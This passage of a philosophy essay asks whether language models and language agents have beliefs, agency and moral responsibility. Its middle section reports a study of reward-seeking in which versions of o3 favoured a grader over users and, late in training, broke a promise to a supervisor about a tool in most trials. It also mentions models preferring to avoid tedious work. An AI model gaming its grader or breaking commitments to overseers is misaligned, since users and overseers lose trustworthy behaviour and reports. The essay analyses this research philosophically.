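They concede that some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, thinks that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. If language agents have no experiences, they are at best borderline believers on his theory. On another theory, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without feelings wants nothing. Some functionalists define belief by how human minds work, and language agents work very differently.

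The case that these AI systems have beliefs and desires is good, but counting the theories they satisfy is not enough. Interpretationism and dispositionalism are closely related, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, so satisfying both is not much stronger evidence than satisfying one. Davidson also thought that a thinker needs a history of interacting with the things it thinks about. The agents in Smallville have no such history with balloons, for example, because they have never seen one.

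The example also raises a doubt about whose desire it is. We can predict what Hamlet will do by asking what he wants, even though he doesn't exist, and perhaps the language model is likewise only writing a story about somebody who wants a party. This objection is strong while everything happens inside a simulation, but it becomes weaker when the system acts in the world. If an actor playing a carer makes lunch for Nadia's father in his kitchen, her father really gets lunch. Similarly, if a system "plays" a scheduler by ringing real carers, finding replacements for those who are ill and rearranging the week around a bank holiday, it becomes harder to say how playing a scheduler differs from being one.

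Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also think the files matter. On their account, an agent's actions and goals depend on its surroundings, what it can do, and what it has learned as an individual, and its actions change all of these. They judge that language models alone don't meet this standard, but that an architecture like Smallville's might if it had further tools.

### Rigid systems and oppressed people

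Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, and say that the systems' goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". They object that designers fix the objectives in advance, and they argue that the systems also fail a test of *adaptability*. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings, but they say that a language model like ChatGPT, which has learned from a fixed body of text, can't learn from experience as it goes along or change its own behaviour.

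A language model's weights largely don't learn from experience after training, but the model can take account of what somebody has just said in a conversation, and a language agent can store what it learned on Monday and use it on Friday. Some people with brain damage can't form new lasting memories, but they still make tea and answer the door. So a lack of permanent learning limits what an agent can become, but it doesn't seem to stop something from acting now.

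Wang's results are also some evidence against the claim that these systems pursue only outcomes that somebody specified. Companies want AI systems to do tedious work, so it is unlikely that any of them deliberately trained a system to avoid it. But Wang and colleagues could not test the models before their later training, so they can't tell where the preference for avoiding tedious work came from.

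Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about *autonomous agency*, which requires an agent to set its own goals, have worthwhile options, and be able to examine and revise its values. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He chooses, but nobody would say he directs his own life. They also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training has given the systems values they can't criticise.

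These comparisons support the conclusion that current systems lack autonomy. But the man in the pit still decides when to drink, and someone who grew up under oppression still acts on her values. If AI systems resemble these people, that is a reason to think they are agents of a limited kind. Formosa and colleagues accept that future systems might have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

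### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his objection on how language models produce text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The software then usually picks one at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers on different days, which can look as if the model has changed its mind.

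Keshet denies that this is a choice, because randomness makes the output vary without making anyone its author. He argues that an agent is responsible for something only if it can commit itself to it, which requires states that mean something to the agent and the ability to regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models are like thermometers in this respect. A person who says there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room is only broken, because the number means nothing to it.

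He is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but someone who thinks that language models choose can locate the choice in the calculation before the draw. Suppose that Nadia's system is deciding whether to cancel the visit, and calculates a 98% probability for "keep" and 2% for "cancel". Everything that matters to whether it chooses has already happened in that calculation. Engineers can also switch off the randomness and make the system take the most probable token every time, and this wouldn't turn a system that doesn't choose into one that does, or the other way round.

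Keshet thinks that language models only do statistics. Even when a model writes out its reasoning first, he says, it is still producing likely sequences of tokens and doesn't recognise the reasons *as* reasons. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, says this kind of argument confuses the goal of training with the mechanism that achieves it. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but the best way to predict may be to build an internal model of the world and reason with it. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this process produced humans who can do algebra.

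Ajayi's results fit this reply fairly well. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more coherent, so the written steps evidently affected those choices. But extra steps can also improve a calculation, so this doesn't prove that the models were weighing reasons.

Keshet also objects to Dennett's criterion. He says that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make the beliefs mean anything to the system. This is a fair objection to the criterion as a definition, but it is less effective against List, who offers the success of these predictions as evidence and can ask what else would explain it. Keshet answers that models reproduce patterns from human writing. For example, he says a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat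 either as binding.

### Changing what a model believes

Whether a system responds to reasons is harder to test than whether it responds to words. Imagine that Nadia's system restores any cancelled visit if the complaint contains the word "lawyer". Its behaviour depends on what people write, but it would also restore a visit for someone who only mentioned that their son is a lawyer. A system that responds to reasons should do the same thing when someone gives the same reason in different words, and should stop doing it when the reason no longer applies.

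Fischer and Ravizza define a *weak* form of reasons-responsiveness. As Sekatskaya explains it, an agent has it if, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. She thinks current language models arguably qualify. Their makers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares this to a friend asking for your opinion of his mediocre novel. No fixed rule determines what you should say, so you have to find a compromise by thinking about what he wants and how much truth he can take.

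But a model trained on the many tactful reviews people have written could imitate one. To rule out imitation, researchers would have to give a model a reason that wasn't in its training data and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to seek high scores from their *grader*, the automatic process that scores their answers during training, instead of doing what people want. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model replied "4".

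A model may not believe claims in its instructions, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write code in opposite ways, each using the one it believes the grader rewards.

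The grader and the users had to want conflicting things, because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users would like it too. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

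*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* then applies its method to honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the opposite. The paper reports how often each copy broke its promise.

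| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions came from a stage of development without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers tested mostly programming tasks, and a model might behave differently on other kinds of tasks.

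Even so, this is the best evidence here that a language model can be reasons-responsive. In the late version, changing a belief changed what the model did, in the way that would make sense if the model wanted to please the grader. This change is hard to explain as a response to wording, since the documents came in many styles and the model encountered the promise in a quite different setting. The result also bears on List's condition of causal control. His test is whether the action would have been different if the belief had been different, and Højmark and colleagues found that the action changed when they changed the belief.

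A defender of Keshet could say that this is still only agent-like behaviour, because neither the belief nor the promise means anything to the model. But it is difficult to say what the model would have to do differently if they did. It combines a belief about the grader with something like a desire for the grader's approval, and acts on both in a situation that the documents didn't describe. On the dispositional theory of belief and desire, this is minimal agency to a small degree, and more than was required of the dog under the oak tree. On Schwitzgebel's theory, it is at most a borderline case, whatever experiments on behaviour show.

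The late model fits Keshet's description in another way. It treats its promise as binding only if it thinks the grader does. A man who kept his word only when he expected to lose marks for breaking it would be responding to reasons, perhaps very well, but he would not understand what a promise is. He would be much like the fraudster who checks his figures but feels he owes his victims nothing. The early version of o3 was less sensitive to the grader's wishes, so more training made the model better at responding to one kind of reason without making it more trustworthy.

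Whether anything like this model could be a responsible agent depends on whether it can treat a complaint as a reason to act differently. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, because the supervisor in their experiment never complains. Researchers could keep the model's beliefs about the grader fixed, have the supervisor explain what went wrong because of the broken promise, and see whether the model keeps its next promise when doing so lowers its marks.

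## Can the rationality premises be defended without assuming the conclusion?

A sceptic who says that no machine can treat a complaint as a reason, simply because it is a machine, begs the question. Nobody would have grounds for that premise without already believing that machines aren't responsible agents. An experiment on how a model responds to complaints couldn't change this sceptic's mind, because he wouldn't accept any result as evidence against his view.

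The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls begging the question an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, since it concerns people's grounds for believing the premises. We therefore can't detect it just by reading a premise. A speaker who says "No machine wants anything" begs the question if her only ground is that machines aren't agents, but not if she has examined the machines and found nothing in them that works like a desire.

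### Can a thought experiment beg the question?

On his Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi page about Wolf's robot, Berkich calls the example "egregiously question-begging" if the robot is supposed to behave just like a person with nobody operating it. The charge is puzzling, because asking people to imagine something isn't asking them to believe it. A friend who says "suppose you won the lottery" doesn't have to prove that you will.

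The assumption also seems to help Berkich more than Wolf, because Wolf's verdict becomes harder to accept as the robot behaves more like a person. An example designed to favour her would have used a clumsy robot.

Perhaps Berkich means that Wolf assumes something could behave like a person without being a responsible agent. Anyone who thinks the behaviour is enough for responsible agency will say this is impossible. But Berkich assumes the opposite, which Wolf would deny, so neither can use the example to persuade the other.

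A thought experiment consists of a description and a verdict, and the verdict is usually the problem. The Philosophers' Magazine discusses a successful example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. A man sees what looks like smoke and concludes that there is a fire. There is one, but he is looking at a cloud of insects. His belief is reasonable and true, but he doesn't know that there is a fire, so the theory that knowledge is just reasonable true belief must be false. The example works because the verdict is clear "independently of the theory", so even someone who accepted the theory would find it compelling.

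Wolf's verdict on the operated robot comes close to this standard, since people who disagree about machines can agree that a robot isn't to blame for what somebody else made it do. Her verdict is much less secure when nobody is operating the robot, though some of her wording makes it seem more secure than it is. She says that the robot's thoughts only "look or sound like reasons", which assumes part of what she needs to establish. It would be just as unfair to say that the robot listens to complaints and apologises, because only an agent can do that. A neutral description would explain what happens inside the robot when someone complains. If the robot looked up a stored reply, nearly everyone would agree with Wolf, but the reason for her verdict would then be the mechanism.

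### Attitudes and facts

We usually assume that we resent and thank people because they are responsible for what they do. Many of Strawson's followers reverse this explanation, holding that what it is to be responsible depends somehow on our practice of resenting and thanking. Beglin's *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the “Facts as We Know Them”* describes a dilemma that Patrick Todd has raised for this reversal. If someone is responsible because it is *appropriate* to hold her responsible, we still need to know what makes it appropriate. If she is responsible because we *do* hold her responsible, a community could make toddlers responsible just by blaming them, which is absurd.

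The argument about machines has trouble whether or not a thing's responsibility depends on how we treat it. If it does, our managing and repairing machines is what their lack of responsible agency consists in, not evidence for it. The premise about machines would then repeat the conclusion in other words, and it would become false if enough people started resenting chatbots. If instead some fact about machines makes the objective attitude appropriate, we need to know that fact, and we can then argue from it directly.

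A defender could reply that we sometimes detect facts we can't name. You can smell that milk has gone off without knowing any chemistry, and perhaps we similarly detect that machines lack a will when we don't resent them. But we trust our noses because people who ignored them became ill. Nobody has checked our feelings about machines against independent facts about agency, and people's feelings differ. Many of Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system for the hacking.

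In *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, De Mesel and Heyndels defend a more plausible version of the reversal. They think our practices fix the *criteria* for responsibility, while the world settles who meets them. They compare this with the word "table". Treating a chair as a table doesn't make it one. If everybody called chairs "tables" for long enough, the word would come to mean something else, which they write as "table\*". Chairs would then be tables\*, but still not tables. Similarly, people who knowingly and systematically blamed the severely mentally ill would have a different concept, responsibility\*.

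Suppose that in twenty years most people resent AI systems that lie to them. They may resent the systems because they think the systems can understand a complaint and act on it. Their criteria would then be the same as ours, and the resentment would be fitting only if the systems had these abilities. Or people may resent the systems while knowing that the systems understand nothing, in which case they would only be treating them as responsible\*. De Mesel and Heyndels also point out that our practices determine what would count as a witch, but nobody whom people treated as a witch ever was one.

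Beglin thinks we can judge our practices by the concerns they express. A restaurant kitchen exists to get food to customers efficiently, so we can criticise how it runs when the food is slow, even if every cook follows the rules. Blame expresses concerns that humans have by nature, such as whether others act with good or ill will. This explains how a whole community could be wrong to blame toddlers. It also gives us a reason to ask whether a machine has good or ill will, but it doesn't settle the question.

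### Wallace's condition

Wallace (1994), in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, identifies the kind of fact that the argument needs. According to a passage quoted in *Feeling Good*, First Things' review of the book, he first asks what it is to hold someone responsible, then uses principles of fairness to work out when we may do so. On his view, you hold someone responsible if you are liable to feel resentment, indignation or guilt when she violates a moral demand, or at least believe that such a feeling would be appropriate. This is fair only if she has what he calls powers of reflective self-control, meaning she can grasp moral reasons and control her behaviour in light of them. As Russell (2011) explains in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, this supplies the account of moral capacity missing from Strawson's lecture.

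With this condition, the argument about machines becomes simpler:

1. A responsible agent can grasp moral reasons and control its behaviour in the light of them.
2. No machine can do this.
3. So no machine is a responsible agent.

This argument doesn't depend on the objective attitude. It also doesn't have to beg the question, because researchers could test a machine for these powers without first deciding whether it was responsible. But the second premise now needs evidence about what machines can do, and how we treat them doesn't provide that evidence.

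Fairness may have little to do with machines. It is unfair to blame a toddler for something she couldn't understand, partly because blame can hurt her. Blaming a thermostat isn't unfair, because it has no interests that blame could harm. If a more sophisticated machine has no such interests either, then resenting it does it no injustice, but mistakenly supposes that it can grasp moral reasons.

In a review of the book, Fischer (1996) doubts that Wallace's powers are enough for responsibility. He imagines someone electronically implanting a new value in a person's brain, along with a short-term reluctance to think about it. The person then deliberately does something wrong. The person's powers of self-control are intact, but Fischer thinks that, at least in the short term, he isn't responsible. If so, the history of an action matters too. The example is about a human being, so someone who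 adds a condition about history in response can't be accused of inventing it to exclude machines.

### Strawson's later argument

Strawson came to accept that he had begged a question himself, or else had argued invalidly. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, describes a criticism by the philosopher Rajendra Prasad, who set out part of Strawson's lecture roughly like this:

1. Reactive attitudes are inappropriate if someone didn't act deliberately, was in an abnormal state, or is outside the reach of moral appraisal.
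2. Determinism doesn't imply that any of these things is true.
3. So determinism doesn't imply that reactive attitudes are inappropriate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because determinism might make the attitudes inappropriate by itself. Strawson could have repaired the argument by adding that *only* the three listed conditions make them inappropriate. But then he would have assumed that determinism doesn't make them inappropriate, which is what he wanted to prove. In 1995 he conceded that Prasad had shown this "conclusively".

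Someone could make the same mistake in defence of machines. Nadia's system isn't a child, isn't deranged and didn't cancel the visit by accident, so none of the usual pleas applies. It doesn't follow that she can fittingly resent it. Being a machine might be another reason not to resent it, which nobody listed when only humans answered complaints. But a sceptic can't simply add "being a machine" to the list either.

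After conceding Prasad's point, Strawson argued directly that responsibility is compatible with determinism. He accepted that we are responsible only if we could have acted otherwise, and explained what he took this to mean. De Mesel finds six conditions in his answer:

- Nothing overwhelming compelled the agent.
- The agent had the material and mental resources to do something else.
- The agent had the opportunity to do something else.
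- The agent knew what he was doing.
- The agent was aware of other possibilities.
- The agent chose in the light of his beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral ones.

Strawson did not think these conditions imply that any event lacks a cause. When we say that a man could easily have helped, for example, we may mean that he was strong enough or had the money. If someone replies that it wasn't in his nature to help, we are likely to condemn the man more.

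An opponent such as Pereboom would say the list is incomplete. De Mesel thinks Strawson's answer depends on why we have the concept of responsibility. We have it because we care about the good or ill will people show, so a condition belongs on the list only if it bears on that. Even if determinism is true, treading on someone's hand by accident seems very different from doing it out of contempt. An opponent would have to show that determinism removes this difference. This gives even someone who doesn't already hold Strawson's view a reason to accept it.

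We can state the six conditions without mentioning resentment, so we can apply them to Nadia's system before deciding which attitude to take. They also don't require an agent to be human, alive or undesigned. "It wasn't in its programming to tell the truth" sounds like an excuse, whereas "it wasn't in his nature" sounds like an accusation. A sceptic has to explain this difference without assuming that the man is an agent and the system isn't. The best explanation is probably that the man knew he was lying and could have chosen not to because lying is wrong, while the system may not have known that it was lying or that lying is wrong.

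### Leaving machines until last

The best way to avoid begging the question is to settle what agency requires before thinking about machines:

1. Decide which grade of agency is in question.
2. Collect cases that don't involve machines, preferring those on which people who disagree about machines agree.
3. Find a condition that gives the right answers in these cases, and explain why it matters.
4. Apply it to machines. If the result is unwelcome, change the condition only for a reason that doesn't depend on what you think about machines.

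Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, tests the claim that responsibility requires consciousness, roughly as follows. Children and people with dementia are conscious, but we don't normally hold them responsible, so consciousness isn't enough. Companies aren't conscious, but we blame, boycott and punish them, so he concludes that consciousness isn't necessary either. The evidence from children is much stronger than the evidence from companies, because people disagree about whether a company itself deserves blame.

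Wallace's condition does well on this test. It exempts cats, toddlers and people whose delusions prevent them from grasping moral reasons, and includes most adults. It also has an obvious rationale, since it makes little sense to demand something of a being that can't understand the demand. To apply the condition to Nadia's system, somebody would first have to find out what the system can do.

Groups are a useful test because they are artificial but aren't machines. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that an agent is anything that represents how things are, has some motivation for how they should be, and acts to make them that way. To be responsible, it must also face a morally significant choice and be able to judge its options. Courtenage reports that Pettit also requires enough control to choose between them. A company that can either treat its chemical waste or dump it in a river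 might meet all these conditions through its policies, committees and votes.

Laukyte (2017) argues in *Artificial agents among us* that if an artificial agent meets the conditions that groups meet, it would be inconsistent to deny it similar rights. She notes that List and Pettit seem to reject the comparison, but says they had a very simple robot in mind. Her argument holds as long as groups meet the conditions without relying on anything that machines lack.

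Courtenage thinks they do rely on something machines lack. He compares designing a machine to secretly manipulating a person. Suppose X wants Z to suffer. If X only prevents Y from doing anything that would spare Z, and Y willingly chooses one of the cruel options left, Y may still be responsible. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y can't even think of sparing Z, Y isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks designers control machines' choices in this second way. Founders control a company's aims too, but the company's choices depend on human members who can choose freely. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were loose enough.

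Courtenage is right to start with a manipulated human being, but his example establishes less than he needs. Y already had a mind of his own when X interfered with it, so he is like Beth, not Ernie. The example supports a condition against overriding an agent's values, but not one against supplying the values it starts with.

Ordinary companies show at most that a responsible agent needn't be a single organism; they can't show whether it must include people. Imagining a company that gradually replaces all its staff with software wouldn't settle this. Whether we could still blame the company after the last employee had left is a question about machines, and people will probably answer it according to what they already think of software.

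A more serious limit of the procedure is that every uncontroversial minimal agent is alive. Suppose one philosopher says that a minimal agent must pursue goals guided by something like beliefs and desires, and another adds that it must be alive. They will agree about every cat, baby and tree, so we can't use these cases to decide who is right. We have to ask what the requirement of life would explain.

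*Enactivists* answer by basing agency on the way living things are organised. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. The conditions of its own existence must set standards for it, as a bacterium's need for food does. It must also actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models and concluded that they aren't agents.

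The three conditions date from 2009, before large language models existed, so they weren't chosen to exclude such models. But companies are a problem for anyone who thinks agency requires life. A company decides whom to employ, goes bankrupt if it doesn't earn enough, and changes its dealings with customers to avoid bankruptcy. It may therefore meet something like all three conditions without being an organism.

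### The premises compared

Ted's trap gives some support to Berkich's premise that a designed and programmed thing has only derived agency, because people who disagree about robots can agree that the trap only carries out Ted's decision. But the example doesn't support the same claim about everything that anyone might design. Someone who thinks a sophisticated robot could act for its own reasons has no grounds to accept the general premise, so using it against her begs the question.

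Baker uses the example of the man who lost his memory to argue that machines lack a first-person perspective. But she also has to assume that machines can't have a perspective that their rules don't give them, and her opponents have no reason to agree.

Davidson didn't beg the question against machines, because he thought an artefact could meet his condition. The problem with his condition is that it excludes cats. The Kantian argument begs the question only when it adds that machines aren't free.

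| Premise | Best independent support | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The objective attitude is never the only one that fits a responsible agent | What "responsible agent" means | Nothing, but the premise doesn't cover minimal agents |
| No reactive attitude fits any existing machine | Wallace's condition, with evidence that particular machines can't grasp moral reasons | That the other machines can't either |
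| No reactive attitude could fit any possible machine | None, apart from the arguments below | That even an exact copy of a person couldn't grasp moral reasons |
| A designed and programmed thing has only derived agency | Ted's trap, and people whom others manipulate | That supplying something's first values is like overriding values it already has |
| Only a free being can act on principles, and no machine is free | What it is like to deliberate | That determinism threatens a machine's freedom but not ours |
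| Moral agents like us must feel respect, and computers feel nothing | How people become aware of their duties | That computers have no feelings, and that a machine's moral agency would have to be like ours |
| Only creatures with language have beliefs and intentions | The connection between belief and error | That something can't have a false belief without the concept of one |
| Agents must be able to think "I", and no machine can | The man who has lost his memory | That cats and babies don't act, and that a machine has only what its rules give it |
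| Only living things can act | Every uncontroversial agent is alive | That being alive matters in itself, and not something that living things do |

### Does behaving like an agent make something an agent?

Those who think that machines are agents can beg the question too. Their simplest argument is:

1. Anything that behaves like an agent is an agent.
2. Some machines behave like agents.
3. So some machines are agents.

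Saying that Nadia's system lied to her and then apologised does not support the second premise without assuming the conclusion. Only agents lie and apologise, so this description already assumes that the system is an agent. A sceptic will accept only that it sent her a false sentence about a carer's illness, and later a sentence containing the word "sorry".

Technical vocabulary can have the same effect. As List mentions, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig characterise artificial intelligence in terms of agency. Their characterisation may be useful for defining a field of engineering, but it doesn't show that any program acts in the sense that a cat does.

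List makes the more careful claim that the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents. But he bases this on Dennett's criterion, which a critic may not accept. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a strategy for explaining and predicting how things behave, with no implications for what they are really like. On that view, we need separate evidence that a machine has intentions.

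List can find support in how we treat cats and one-year-olds. We credit them with desires largely because this explains what they do, and hardly anyone thinks we should wait for better evidence. But such evidence can mislead, as it did when people attributed agency to Heider and Simmel's moving shapes. It is also less reliable for language models than for cats, because language models learn from text that describes how agents behave.

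Behaviour is even weaker evidence for the higher grades of agency. Laukyte says we can judge an artificial agent's behaviour as rational or irrational *as if* there were a mind behind it, without claiming that there is one. A thermostat that registers 15 degrees, has a target of 25 and sets the temperature to 10 would fail this test. An ordinary thermostat might pass, so she adds further conditions before granting any rights, including an understanding of moral significance. But she allows that we may infer this understanding from behaviour too, so the understanding may also be only "as if".

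Courtenage's initial case for machine responsibility, which he later rejects because of the problem about design, has a similar gap. He suggests that a machine could get a concept of harm from its code, or by learning from examples what harm "looks like". But a program can learn from many examples to recognise photographs of injuries without knowing that there is anything wrong with injuring people.

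Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a better strategy, because they take theories that philosophers developed mainly to explain human minds and apply them to language agents. One of these theories defines beliefs and desires by the platitudes of everyday psychology, for example, that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Designers make a language agent's stored sentences function as these platitudes describe, so the theory implies almost directly that the agent has beliefs and desires. A sceptic could reply that the definition may be too broad if it is this easy to build something that satisfies it.

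*Psychofunctionalists*, who define mental states by how human minds actually work, may disagree. Ordinary human beings satisfy both definitions, so they can't help us choose between the theories, but animals might. An octopus's nervous system is organised very differently from ours. If an octopus that opens a jar really wants the crab inside, then desire doesn't require a mind that works just like a human one, and a psychofunctionalist would need another reason to say that no machine wants anything.
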